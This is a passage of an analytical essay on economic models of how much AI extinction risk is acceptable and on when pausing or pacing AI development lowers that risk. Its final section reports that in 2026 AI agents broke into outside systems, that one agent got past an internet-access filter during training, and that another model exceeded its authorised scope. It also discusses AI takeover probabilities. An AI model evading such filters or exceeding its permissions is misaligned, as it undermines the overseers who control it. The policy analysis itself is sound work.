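Today *c* is 1, so *u* is 6. Doubling consumption raises *u* to 6.5 and a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, but no amount of consumption takes it above 7. People can gain at most one unit from consuming more, and they would lose all six in an extinction, which takes *u* to zero. In the October 2025 slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones remarks that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, and that people need more years to enjoy the high living standards they already have.

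His second model does not require a guess about the risk. Launching AI brings a one-off chance that everyone dies, and the model gives the highest chance at which launching is still better than never launching. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent and 1 percent of people die each year. The planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year on top of that mortality, so wellbeing effectively loses 2 percent of its weight each year. For *γ* = 2, the whole future is then worth

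7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

years of today's consumption without AI. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, it is worth

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 342.

A gamble on the second future is worth taking if its chance of success is above 325/342, so the risk of extinction must be below 4.9 percent. If AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, the future would be worth 7/0.02, or 350, and the limit would be 7.1 percent. The limit is this low partly because people would get richer anyway. If the alternative were today's consumption forever, worth 300, infinite wealth would justify a risk of up to 14 percent.

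Jones's limits for different assumptions are as follows:

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Disagreement among growth forecasters therefore matters less than one might expect. If AI raised growth only to 3.5 percent, economists' median forecast for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress, the highest acceptable extinction risk at *γ* = 2 would be about 2 percent. Infinite wealth would raise that limit by five percentage points.

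When *γ* is 1 or less, wellbeing has no upper limit, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one reason he concentrates on higher values of *γ*.

### Lives against lives

The maximum acceptable extinction risk rises sharply if AI also makes people live longer. Halving mortality from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. At *γ* = 2 and 10 percent growth, this raises the maximum acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent.

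Extra consumption is worth less to people as they get richer, but a longer life does not lose value in the same way, because extinction and ordinary mortality are both chances of dying. If an AI carried a 0.5 percent yearly risk of extinction but cut yearly mortality from other causes by 0.5 percentage points, each person's chance of dying in a given year would stay the same.

Even if AI cut mortality by only a tenth, to 0.9 percent a year, the limit at *γ* = 2 and 10 percent growth would roughly double, to just under 10 percent. But the argument covers only medical gains that people cannot get from safer systems, so a drug that a specialised AI could discover would not be a reason to launch a superintelligence.

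In Jones's model, concern for the distant future makes the planner more cautious about extinction only if AI leaves mortality unchanged. Let *r* be the planner's discount rate minus the birth rate. A lower *r*, from less discounting or more births, gives the future more weight. With infinite consumption, *γ* = 2 and no change in mortality, lowering *r* from 1 percent to −0.45 percent reduces the highest extinction risk the planner accepts from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves mortality, the same change in *r* raises that risk from 30 to 91 percent.

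To see why, leave consumption aside. A fall in yearly mortality from *m*₀ to *m*₁ justifies by itself a risk of up to

1 − (*r* + *m*₁) / (*r* + *m*₀).

If mortality is halved from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the acceptable extinction risk is 25 percent when *r* is 1 percent, 50 percent when *r* is zero, and 91 percent when *r* is −0.45 percent. Most of the extra years of life lie far ahead, so a planner who discounts the future less values them more.

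The last figure comes mostly from adding people to the future population, not from curing people now alive. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster forever, and a planner who adds up everybody's wellbeing gives great weight to those extra people. Jones also tries a version in which the same number of people are born each year. In that version, doubling their lifespan doubles the population, which justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. Bostrom's formula for people now alive gives the same figure if a launch doubles their remaining years.

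In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024) tested how much depends on this way of counting people. If AI can double lifespans, it can presumably change birth rates too, and in the original formula a large enough rise in population growth would justify almost any risk. harsimony therefore tried versions in which additional people count for less as the population grows. For AI that raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the highest acceptable extinction risk was 52 percent when every additional person counted fully, 36 percent in a more cautious version and 8 percent in the most cautious. These figures are rough, partly because the middle one depends on the unit used to count people. But they show that much of the tolerance for risk comes from the contested view in population ethics that creating additional happy people makes the world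 better.

### Adding the option to wait

Jones's second model compares launching AI with never launching it. He notes that it may be best to delay the launch until safety work has lowered the risk as far as it can. Including the option to delay changes the results considerably.

The limit is 29 percent when *γ* is 2, growth rises to 10 percent and mortality halves. If each year of waiting cuts the risk by a tenth while the economy keeps growing at 2 percent, Jones's values imply that a planner who starts at a risk of 29 percent should wait about 17 years. One who starts at 10 percent should wait between six and seven. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 5 percent. The 29 percent limit, like Bostrom's limits, is therefore an argument only against a permanent ban.

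Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a post that explains Jones's paper to non-economists, adds the option of waiting to Jones's first model. Houlden first corrects Jones's assumption that all growth stops when people switch AI off, which makes AI look better than it is. Houlden lets the economy keep growing at 2 percent without AI and spreads the risk over time. With *γ* at 1.01, growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent a year, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With *γ* at 2 and an ordinary discount rate, the planner would no longer use the AI.

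Houlden then considers a six-month pause before an AI that brings 30 percent growth and a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent. He assumes the pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of his cases the pause does slightly more harm than good, with losses of around 0.4 percent of the value of the future. The pause helps, by up to 3.3 percent, when *γ* is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 percent. A low *γ* favours the pause because the planner then runs the AI for decades, so the lower yearly risk applies for longer. At higher values the AI runs for only a few years.

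When Houlden let the planner choose the length of the pause, his first results suggested that pausing was seldom worthwhile, though in some cases the best pause lasted 5 or 13 years. In August 2025 he reported an error in this part of the code. The program had stopped at choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall, and the corrected version found worthwhile pauses that the first had missed. His original finding is therefore no longer good evidence against pausing.

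All these results depend on assumptions about how fast waiting lowers the risk. Houlden also points out that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people invest in safety research during it.

### How much to pay for safety

Slowing automation is one way to give up economic gains in return for a lower risk of extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks what share of GDP governments should spend on making it safer. The main calculation counts only people now alive.

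Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones acknowledges that the analogy is limited because the pandemic was fairly short and few people think 4 percent was the ideal amount. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York adds in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that Covid clearly killed people and the cost of the response was well defined, whereas both the danger from AI and the remedies are more speculative.

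Jones's second argument is firmer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that price, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year. These figures are the maximum that people should pay if the spending removes the whole risk.

To allow for less effective spending, Jones builds a model with a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and each full year's worth of GDP spent removes half of what is still removable. Jones finds it best to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. When he runs the model ten million times with randomly chosen values, the best amount to spend averages 8.1 percent of GDP. In 65 percent of the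 runs it is best to spend at least 1 percent of GDP, and in 33 percent it is best to spend nothing, usually because the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

These results are hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones uses. With GDP per head at $85,000, spending 15.8 percent for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. At $10 million a life, cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The formula seems to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. In consistent units, his main example would justify no spending, because spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk too little. The random runs use the same formula, so their results are probably too high as well.

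The basic argument does not depend on the model. In his October 2025 slides, Jones makes the more modest claim that spending a third of 1 percent of American GDP, or $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. Over ten years that comes to about $2,900 a person, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.03 percentage points. It is not obvious that safety research can achieve this, but the condition is far less demanding than the one for spending 15.8 percent.

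In the middle scenario for growth, delaying automation by a year costs the United States about 3 percent of output in every later year, or roughly $3,200 a person annually. Over 40 years, without discounting or further growth, that adds up to about $130,000 a person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1.3 percentage points to be worth it for Americans now alive. The required reduction is smaller if people are much richer by then and miss the money less, or if they care about later generations, and larger if the slowdown also delays cures.

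### A much stricter limit

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner should accept a one-off extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent if AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. This is their main case, which assumes a *γ* of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent. The limit falls to about 0.001 percent if *γ* is 2 and rises to 45 percent if *γ* is 1.

They also consider dangers that come later. If AI were certain to end humanity eventually, the planner in their main case would accept AI only if the end came at least 196 years after it took over. If the danger kept rising with people's consumption, the planner would never accept AI.

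Growiec and Prettner's limits are much lower than Jones's mainly because they measure the value of life differently. Jones sets his scale of wellbeing so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as American data suggest. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing at zero for a person at bare subsistence and assume that people today live enormously far above that level. Their results imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption when *γ* is 1.5, and about 47,000 when *γ* is 2. Nobody behaves as if life were worth that much. Keeping their growth rates, discount rate and *γ* of 1.5 but valuing a year of life at six years of consumption raises the limit from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

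A low limit could still be right, because the price people put on their own safety may not reflect how bad extinction would be. Growiec and Prettner note that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, since families and societies can survive the death of one member. This is a separate argument for caution, and it does not make the 0.28 percent figure more reliable.

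The results for *γ* = 1 are less affected, since a year of life is then worth about eleven years of consumption. With 30 percent growth, the planner would permanently give up 87.5 percent of consumption to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. At that growth rate an economy becomes eight times as rich in seven years, so the sacrifice amounts to reaching the same level of consumption seven years later. A seven-year delay that removed the danger would be better still, because people could keep today's consumption while they waited.

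### How quickly wealth loses its value

Jones's caution about growth depends on *γ* being well above 1, and the evidence for that is mixed. Lashkari tests the assumption against studies of how much more people pay for safety as their incomes rise. In the studies he cites, a 10 percent rise in income raises what people pay by 5 to 10 percent, while Jones's formula with *γ* at 2 predicts a rise of more than 20 percent. Lashkari calculates that the studies imply a *γ* of only 0.3 to 0.8.

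In Jones's first model, with *γ* as low as 0.5, the value of a year of life falls from six years of consumption towards two as people get richer. If the extinction risk is 1 percent a year, the planner never switches the AI off, even though humanity's chance of survival shrinks towards zero.

Most of the estimates that Growiec and Prettner cite, from studies of saving and work for example, put *γ* above 1. These estimates may be a poor guide here, because both kinds of study observe people with today's incomes, while the models depend on the value of an income fifty times as high. Jones prefers higher values of *γ* partly because low ones imply accepting gambles that almost nobody would take. That is a fair reason to distrust a model, but it means that the low limits on risk rest partly on a moral judgement about extinction, which people hoped the calculation would provide.

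### Whose risk, and whose decision

The models imply that poor people should accept more extinction risk than rich people, because the value of a year of life, measured in years of a person's own consumption, rises with consumption. According to Jones's formula with *γ* at 2, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent for AI that brings 10 percent growth. An average American would accept up to 1.7 percent, and someone who consumes twice the average up to 0.8 percent.

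*At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports Jones's suggestion that poorer countries might tolerate more danger from AI because extra income matters more to poor people. This makes some sense, but the gains would have to reach them. If most of the income goes to owners of capital in rich countries, poor people share the risk without getting the growth meant to justify it.

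The formula also gives implausible results at low incomes. With *γ* at 2, wellbeing falls below zero when consumption is less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, this means billions of people would be better off dead. They plainly don't think so, which is a good reason not to use Jones's figures to decide what risk people in poor countries should accept.

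In reality, no planner chooses for everyone. SIEPR quotes Jones saying that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner make the same point about company heads and political leaders, and add that competition may push them to take a gamble they would rather avoid. A company that launches a dangerous system can keep much of the profit while the rest of the world bears most of the risk. Jones argues in his slides that AI companies do not fully account for this risk to others, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would slow development somewhat. The difference between private and public interests is a reason for governments to intervene, but the models do not show that a ban or a pause would work better than a tax, or that one country's law would bind its rivals.

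The last assumption in Jones's models is that a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of people. Each individual faces the same chance of dying in both cases. The models also have births rise and fall with the population, so killing a tenth of people makes every later generation a tenth smaller. This leaves out Parfit's point that even a few survivors could keep civilisation going. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two cases as different and that this could justify lower limits on acceptable risk. If extinction counts as twice as bad as the deaths of everyone alive plus the lost future wellbeing in the model, every limit in his second model is halved. At *γ* = 2 and 10 percent growth, the acceptable risk falls from 4.9 to about 2.4 percent, or from 29 to about 15 percent if AI also halves mortality.

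## Models of whether delay makes AI safer

Calculations of the best time to launch superintelligence, including Bostrom's, usually assume that each year of waiting lowers the risk by some fixed percentage. A slowdown is worthwhile only if something like this is true, and it may not be, because waiting can also prolong the danger.

### Danger that comes with time and danger that comes with progress

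In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given ability in use. It grows each month, because the system gets new chances to act against its makers' wishes or help someone do harm. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. It grows with each gain in ability, however long the gain takes.

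Suppose, for illustration, that the state hazard is 0.5 percent a month and that moving from today's systems to the most advanced ones carries a step hazard of 10 percent in all. If the move takes *n* months, the total hazard is

*H* = 0.005 × *n* + 0.10,

and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). That is 14.8 percent if the move takes a year and 19.7 percent if it takes two. The slower path adds a year of state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged, so slowing down does harm if nothing else happens in the meantime.

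Safety research can reverse this result. If a laboratory first waits a year and uses the time to find methods that make every later system safer, the wait adds at most 0.06 to the total hazard but removes some share of the 0.16 that would come later. The wait lowers the total hazard if research cuts the later hazard by more than about 37.5 percent.

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) use this kind of accounting to show that faster development can lower the total risk when standing still is not safe. In the example, a laboratory that made the same advance in six months would face a 12.2 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 14.8 percent. Aschenbrenner had also argued earlier for faster growth because a richer society values extra consumption less and so puts more of its research into safety. But the economist Li Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier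 Compute* (2026) that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single quantity, so a society can choose only how fast to develop it. Their argument leaves out the possibility that a government could hold back stronger systems while safety research continued.

The calculation also assumes that an advance is equally dangerous at any speed. But if faster progress leaves people less time to test each new system, slowing down lowers the hazard of each step and could help even without new safety methods.

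### Learning by waiting and learning by use

A government may also want to wait because it does not yet know whether a technology is dangerous. Suppose a new system has a 90 percent chance of being harmless and worth 1 a year for ten years. It has a 10 percent chance of doing damage of 60 that nobody can undo. The average result depends on how people find out which it is:

| What the government does | Average result |
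|---|---|
| Allows full use at once | 3.0 |
| Waits a year, and learns the truth by waiting | 8.1 |
| Waits a year, learns nothing, then allows full use | 2.1 |
| Allows a tenth of full use for a year, and learns the truth from it | 7.6 |
| The same, but a tenth of the use does all the damage | 2.2 |

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) study the case in the second row, in which society learns about the risks as time passes. They find that society should adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a more promising technology more slowly than a less promising one. Joshua Gans (2025) studies learning through use, as in the fourth row, and finds that it generally favours faster adoption.

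People who fear superintelligence mostly fear the case in the last row, where the trial itself causes the damage. The fourth row is more realistic for weaker systems, whose failures people can contain.

Koh and Sanguanmoo observe in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) that earlier studies allowed for only one of the two kinds of learning. Their model includes both. In each period a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may keep most of the gains while bearing only part of the harm. The regulator does not know what the firm has learned or how far the firm's interests differ from everyone else's.

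Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from a hard cap on how far the firm may have scaled up by each date. She adjusts the cap as evidence arrives, setting it at the level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information. The firm pays nothing as long as it stays below the cap. If it scales up more slowly than the cap allows, it does so to keep its options open in case of bad news, which also protects society. A tax offers less protection. Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) found that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk, presumably because the most optimistic ones pay and carry on.

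The cap is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to keep whatever happens, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels. A permanent ban lacks this advantage, and so does a fixed-length pause, because the evidence may change before it ends. But the proof does not determine how strict the cap should be, and a regulator who thinks the technology is safe would set a cap that never slows anyone down.

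### The AI Futures Project's pacing rules

In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposes four rules that the American government could impose on its leading AI companies:

| Rule | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | Companies can store up data for later training |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for safety research | Safety research can also make systems more capable |
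| Only older models may help with AI research | Models at least nine months old | Auditors have to recognise AI research when they see it |
| A cap on risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Everything depends on the assessors' judgement |

The project would deal with the second difficulty by making companies publish their safety research. A company that secretly used the reserved computing power to improve its products would then be paying for research that its competitors could read.

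The forecasters would start with the pause, because it needs the least preparation, then move towards the cap on risk. Under the cap, independent assessors would have access to each company's systems and estimate the danger for the coming period. A company with a good safety case could go ahead, and one that caught its model trying to escape would have to fix the problem or stop. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. The proposed cap is also extremely loose by the standards of other industries such as American aviation, where the rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

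The project would apply the rules firmly once AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Its members' median forecasts put this between 2027 and 2030. They estimate that AI would then take 18 months at full speed to surpass the best human experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75 percent chance that it irreversibly takes over along the way. The cap on risk would lower that chance to about 40 percent. The forecasters say they are highly uncertain and offer these numbers only as examples.

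### Keeping a risk cap and a deadline together

A cap on risk may slow a country's AI so much that a foreign rival overtakes it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan asks whether a government can promise both to cap the monthly hazard and to delay no level of AI ability by more than a year.

The answer depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan works it out backwards from the AI Futures Project's estimates. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent chance to 0.511. He assumes that a one-year pause at the start is what lowers the first to the second. Each month of research must then remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard, so that after twelve months 35.6 percent remains:

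0.356 × 1.386 + 0.018 = 0.511.

The 0.018 is the state hazard during the pause, which is small because the first system is not yet very dangerous. Gan's model assumes, following the AI Futures Project, that a pause works. It therefore shows what would follow if the project were right, but it cannot show that a pause works.

His ceiling is a hazard of 4.9 percent a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. (This is a rate, not a probability, and it means a catastrophe would come after about eleven days on average.) Researchers therefore have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power in safety research, so they need at least 17.2 months. They have 30 months before the deadline, 18 at full speed plus the year of delay.

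A laboratory that did only safety research would never build the final model, so 17.2 months is a minimum. The minimum also rises if research is less productive than Gan assumes. At 57 percent of the assumed productivity it takes up the full 30 months, and below that no rule can keep both promises. (The two 57s are a coincidence.)

Gan then looks for a plan that does work. The laboratory spends a year doing only safety research, then develops AI along its original path, one year late. Computing power doubles every six months in his scenario, so after the year the laboratory has four times as much. Keeping to the original path now takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the laboratory uses the rest for safety.

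This plan works if research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. Between 57 and 69 percent, he cannot say whether any plan works. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe under the plan is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. This comparison slightly understates the benefit, because the 75 percent is based on the productivity Gan assumes, and full speed would be more dangerous if research were less productive.

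Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The loss sounds small because most of that value comes near the end, when computing power is far more plentiful, but customers would get nothing for the first 30 months. In the model, computing power keeps doubling anyway, though companies without paying customers would struggle to buy it. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, seven and a half months of pure safety research would also leave a risk of 8 percent, and customers would lose only 4.1 percent of the value.

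Much of this depends on early research still protecting later systems. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end, the plan would need research to be more productive than Gan assumes. The benefit also depends on the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is far above the medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. If that chance were 10 percent and every hazard shrank in proportion, the same plan would lower it to about 0.6 percent. Customers would still give up 13 percent, but the risk would fall by about nine percentage points instead of 67.

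A government could also require more safety research without slowing AI. In Gan's paper on allocating computing power, moving some computing power from customers to safety research lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is smaller. Every new system still arrives on its original date, but customers lose about 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. The extra research alone would therefore provide part of the benefit people hope to gain from a slowdown.

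Slowing down without useful research can increase the danger, as the simple calculation with state and step hazard suggests. Gan finds that if safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule allowing only older models in AI research would raise it by 16.8 points.

### When to pause

Suppose that a month of safety research removes a share *m* of the later hazard, that the hazard still ahead is *A*, and that the system already in use has a hazard of *w* a month. If the laboratory afterwards continues along the same path, a month's pause lowers the total hazard by about

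*m* × *A* − *w*.

In Gan's scenario this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, at the start. It then shrinks and turns negative just before month 16. By then the system in use is too dangerous for the laboratory to keep using while it waits, and little of the danger is still to come. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, so a government that waited for clear signs of trouble might pause at the worst time.

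The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, because smarter AI systems can help with safety research. Bostrom, who would hurry to a finished system and then pause, expects the same. Gan tests this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of the early knowledge becomes useless. The best time to start a one-year pause then moves from the beginning to month nine, and the remaining risk is 27 percent instead of 30. With only one of these assumptions, the best start stays at or near the beginning. In his scenario, a government that pauses early loses little even if late research is better.

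Gan's scenario begins when AI can do all software engineering, so it is not an argument for pausing today. Some members of the AI Futures Project think aggressive pacing now would help, while others expect it to make little difference.

### Hardware that piles up during a pause

Critics of pauses point out that companies can keep buying chips during a pause. When it ends, they can immediately train much larger systems, and AI may advance faster than it would have without the pause. The AI Futures Project has the same worry about international agreements, which could collapse after years.

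In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if researchers learn nothing during it. Waiting adds 0.028 to the total hazard, but the laboratory then has more computing power and spends less time at each dangerous level, which cuts the hazard by 0.201. Trammell and Aschenbrenner favour speed because it, too, shortens the time spent at dangerous levels. In the same scenario, a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the chance of catastrophe, because the system in use during the wait is already too dangerous.

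The result depends on assuming that a rapid advance is no more dangerous than a slow one, which the critics deny. If hazard rises faster than speed, the rush after a pause could add more risk than the pause removed. A government could avoid this problem by limiting hardware as well as training, for instance with a moratorium on new data centres, but that would also leave less computing power for safety research and for customers.

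### Races between developers

A developer that slows down to be careful may lose to one that doesn't. "Racing to the Precipice" (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this problem as a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can gain speed by skimping on safety. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. Knowing more about each other's progress can too, because teams take more risks when they know the race is close.

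The logic is easy to see in a simple case. Suppose each firm splits its budget between speed and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of all the money that firms spend on speed. If it wins, the chance of disaster equals the fraction of its own budget that it spent on speed. Each firm wants to win a race that does not end in disaster. When *n* equal firms all respond to each other as well as they can, each spends a fraction

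(*n* − 1) / (2*n* − 1)

of its budget on speed. That is 33 percent with two firms and 44 percent with five, and the chance of disaster is the same. If two firms agreed to spend only 10 percent, each would still win half the time and the chance of disaster would fall to 10 percent. But either could gain by breaking the agreement. A firm that cut back to 10 percent alone would win just 23 percent of the time.

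Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result in a fuller model. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed, and the winner's AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off on average. Such firms might welcome a law that stopped them all, which may be one reason people in the industry ask for one.

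Besides a slowdown, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* considers mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer, each of which can improve the outcome in some circumstances. But mergers would leave AI in fewer hands, which Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.

### When one country slows down alone

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, and copying gets slower as less remains to copy. The project therefore thinks that the United States could pause alone for up to a year. It adds that American companies cannot yet protect their systems from foreign spies, so racing ahead might give China stronger AI.

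In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan adds such a rival to his scenario. The follower starts six months behind, develops at full speed and learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The results depend heavily on whether the first country to build the most advanced AI can then protect everyone. In one version it can, and the danger from both countries ends. In the other, the danger from each country continues until that country completes its own development.

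| What happens | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish protects everyone | Chance if both dangers run their course |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| The leader limits AI research to 5% of computing power and puts 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
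| The leader caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| The leader uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Both countries pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

One country's slowdown helps most when it comes early, leaves time for safety research, and ends before a rival catches up. If the rival goes on to build an equally dangerous system that nobody can stop, even a well-timed pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent.

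In Gan's model, the cap on risk backfires, although it is the rule the AI Futures Project prefers. It slows the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most dangerous. The follower then catches up, so the world spends longer with two very dangerous programmes instead of one. But Gan's cap stays fixed, whereas the project would relax its cap if China sped up, so his result counts more against a rigid cap than against the project's proposal.

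Better security makes a pause safer. If the leader halved the rate at which the follower copies its work, the follower would take about 15 months to catch up instead of 12. In the version of the model where the first to finish protects everyone, the leader could then use a longer pause to lower the chance of catastrophe from 29 to 18 percent.

### Agreements and growing computing power

Gan finds little difference in risk between one country pausing and both pausing for the same length of time. After a twelve-month pause, the risk is 29 percent if one country pauses and 27 percent if both do. An agreement helps because it allows a longer pause. The leader loses its lead if it pauses alone for more than a year, whereas a joint pause of three years lowers the risk to 2.3 percent, again assuming that the first to finish protects everyone.

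Each country would still like to continue in secret while the other waits. Gan assigns each side a payoff of 2.5 for a joint pause, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1 for an open race, which is also what follows if inspectors catch the cheat in time. Let *p* be the chance that they do. Cheating does not pay if

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

so *p* must be at least 32 percent. Inspectors therefore don't need to catch every attempt. A country that cheated at this level of inspection would still succeed 68 percent of the time, and what keeps it honest is that it could expect no gain.

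Inspections can be less intensive when a secret programme would need longer to overtake the leader. At the start of the pause, such a programme in the weaker country would take twelve months. But the stock of chips grows during the pause, so a programme that began a year later would take only 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would take 5.7. Inspections therefore have to become more intensive, and each country will pay for them only up to what it gains from the agreement. With Gan's figures, the agreement becomes too expensive after about 19 months, even though neither country's AI has advanced.

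This date depends heavily on the assumptions. The agreement lasts at least 32 months if inspections cost half as much, but never starts if they cost twice as much. If computing power doubles every three months, it lasts only 11 months. A verified promise by both sides to do the same safety research extends the agreement to more than 25 months. Agreement is harder between rivals of similar strength. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to make up a six-month gap, so no agreement would be possible at Gan's inspection costs.

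Gan chose the payoffs himself and warns that his dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The mechanism behind the dates is more convincing than the dates themselves. The AI Futures Project's international plan includes a five-year joint pause, and an agreement that froze AI but let chips accumulate would become harder to police with each year of the pause. Freezing hardware growth too would keep enforcement from getting harder in this way.

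*The Closing Window* (2026) discusses a proposed treaty that would cap training, track AI chips and allow only monitored data centres to receive new ones. If somebody had already built a catastrophically dangerous system, inspectors would also have to monitor its use, even on small groups of chips. A slowdown is therefore easier to enforce before such systems exist.

Limits on research are harder to check than limits on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inspection is easier because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and because few people can currently advance the frontier. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, watching those few people will no longer be enough.

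An agreement also needs a way to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that most proposals plan for one, because broad limits mean forgoing benefits for as long as they last. In Gan's model, the end also matters for safety, because a country has less reason to cheat if the agreement will expire before a secret programme could put it ahead of its rival.

### The companies' own pauses in 2026

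OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. It announced the pause on 18 August, according to Axios. In "Path to Astra" (September 2026), OpenAI says it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (31 August), Anthropic reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

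OpenAI had tightened its internal controls in August. Even so, on 20 September, about three weeks after the large run resumed, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

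These pauses show that a leading company can interrupt its most important work at short notice, but not whether a long slowdown would make AI safer. At the rate Gan assumes, two weeks of safety research would remove only about 4 percent of the later hazard, far too little to observe. No comparable company had the same problems and carried on, so nobody can tell what the pauses prevented.

They are also a poor guide to what companies would do under pressure. Both companies were responding to embarrassing failures that they had to fix anyway, and each chose which work to stop. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, which left the decision to the company. Under the AI Futures Project's cap on risk, that decision would depend on outside assessors.

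## What earlier forced slowdowns cost and achieved

The AI companies' pauses of 2026 were too short and too recent to reveal what a long restriction would cost. Governments and scientists have held back other technologies for longer, and in some cases economists have estimated how many people died as a result. The best-studied cases are these, with the nuclear shutdowns in Japan and Germany listed separately:

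| Restriction | Feared harm | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
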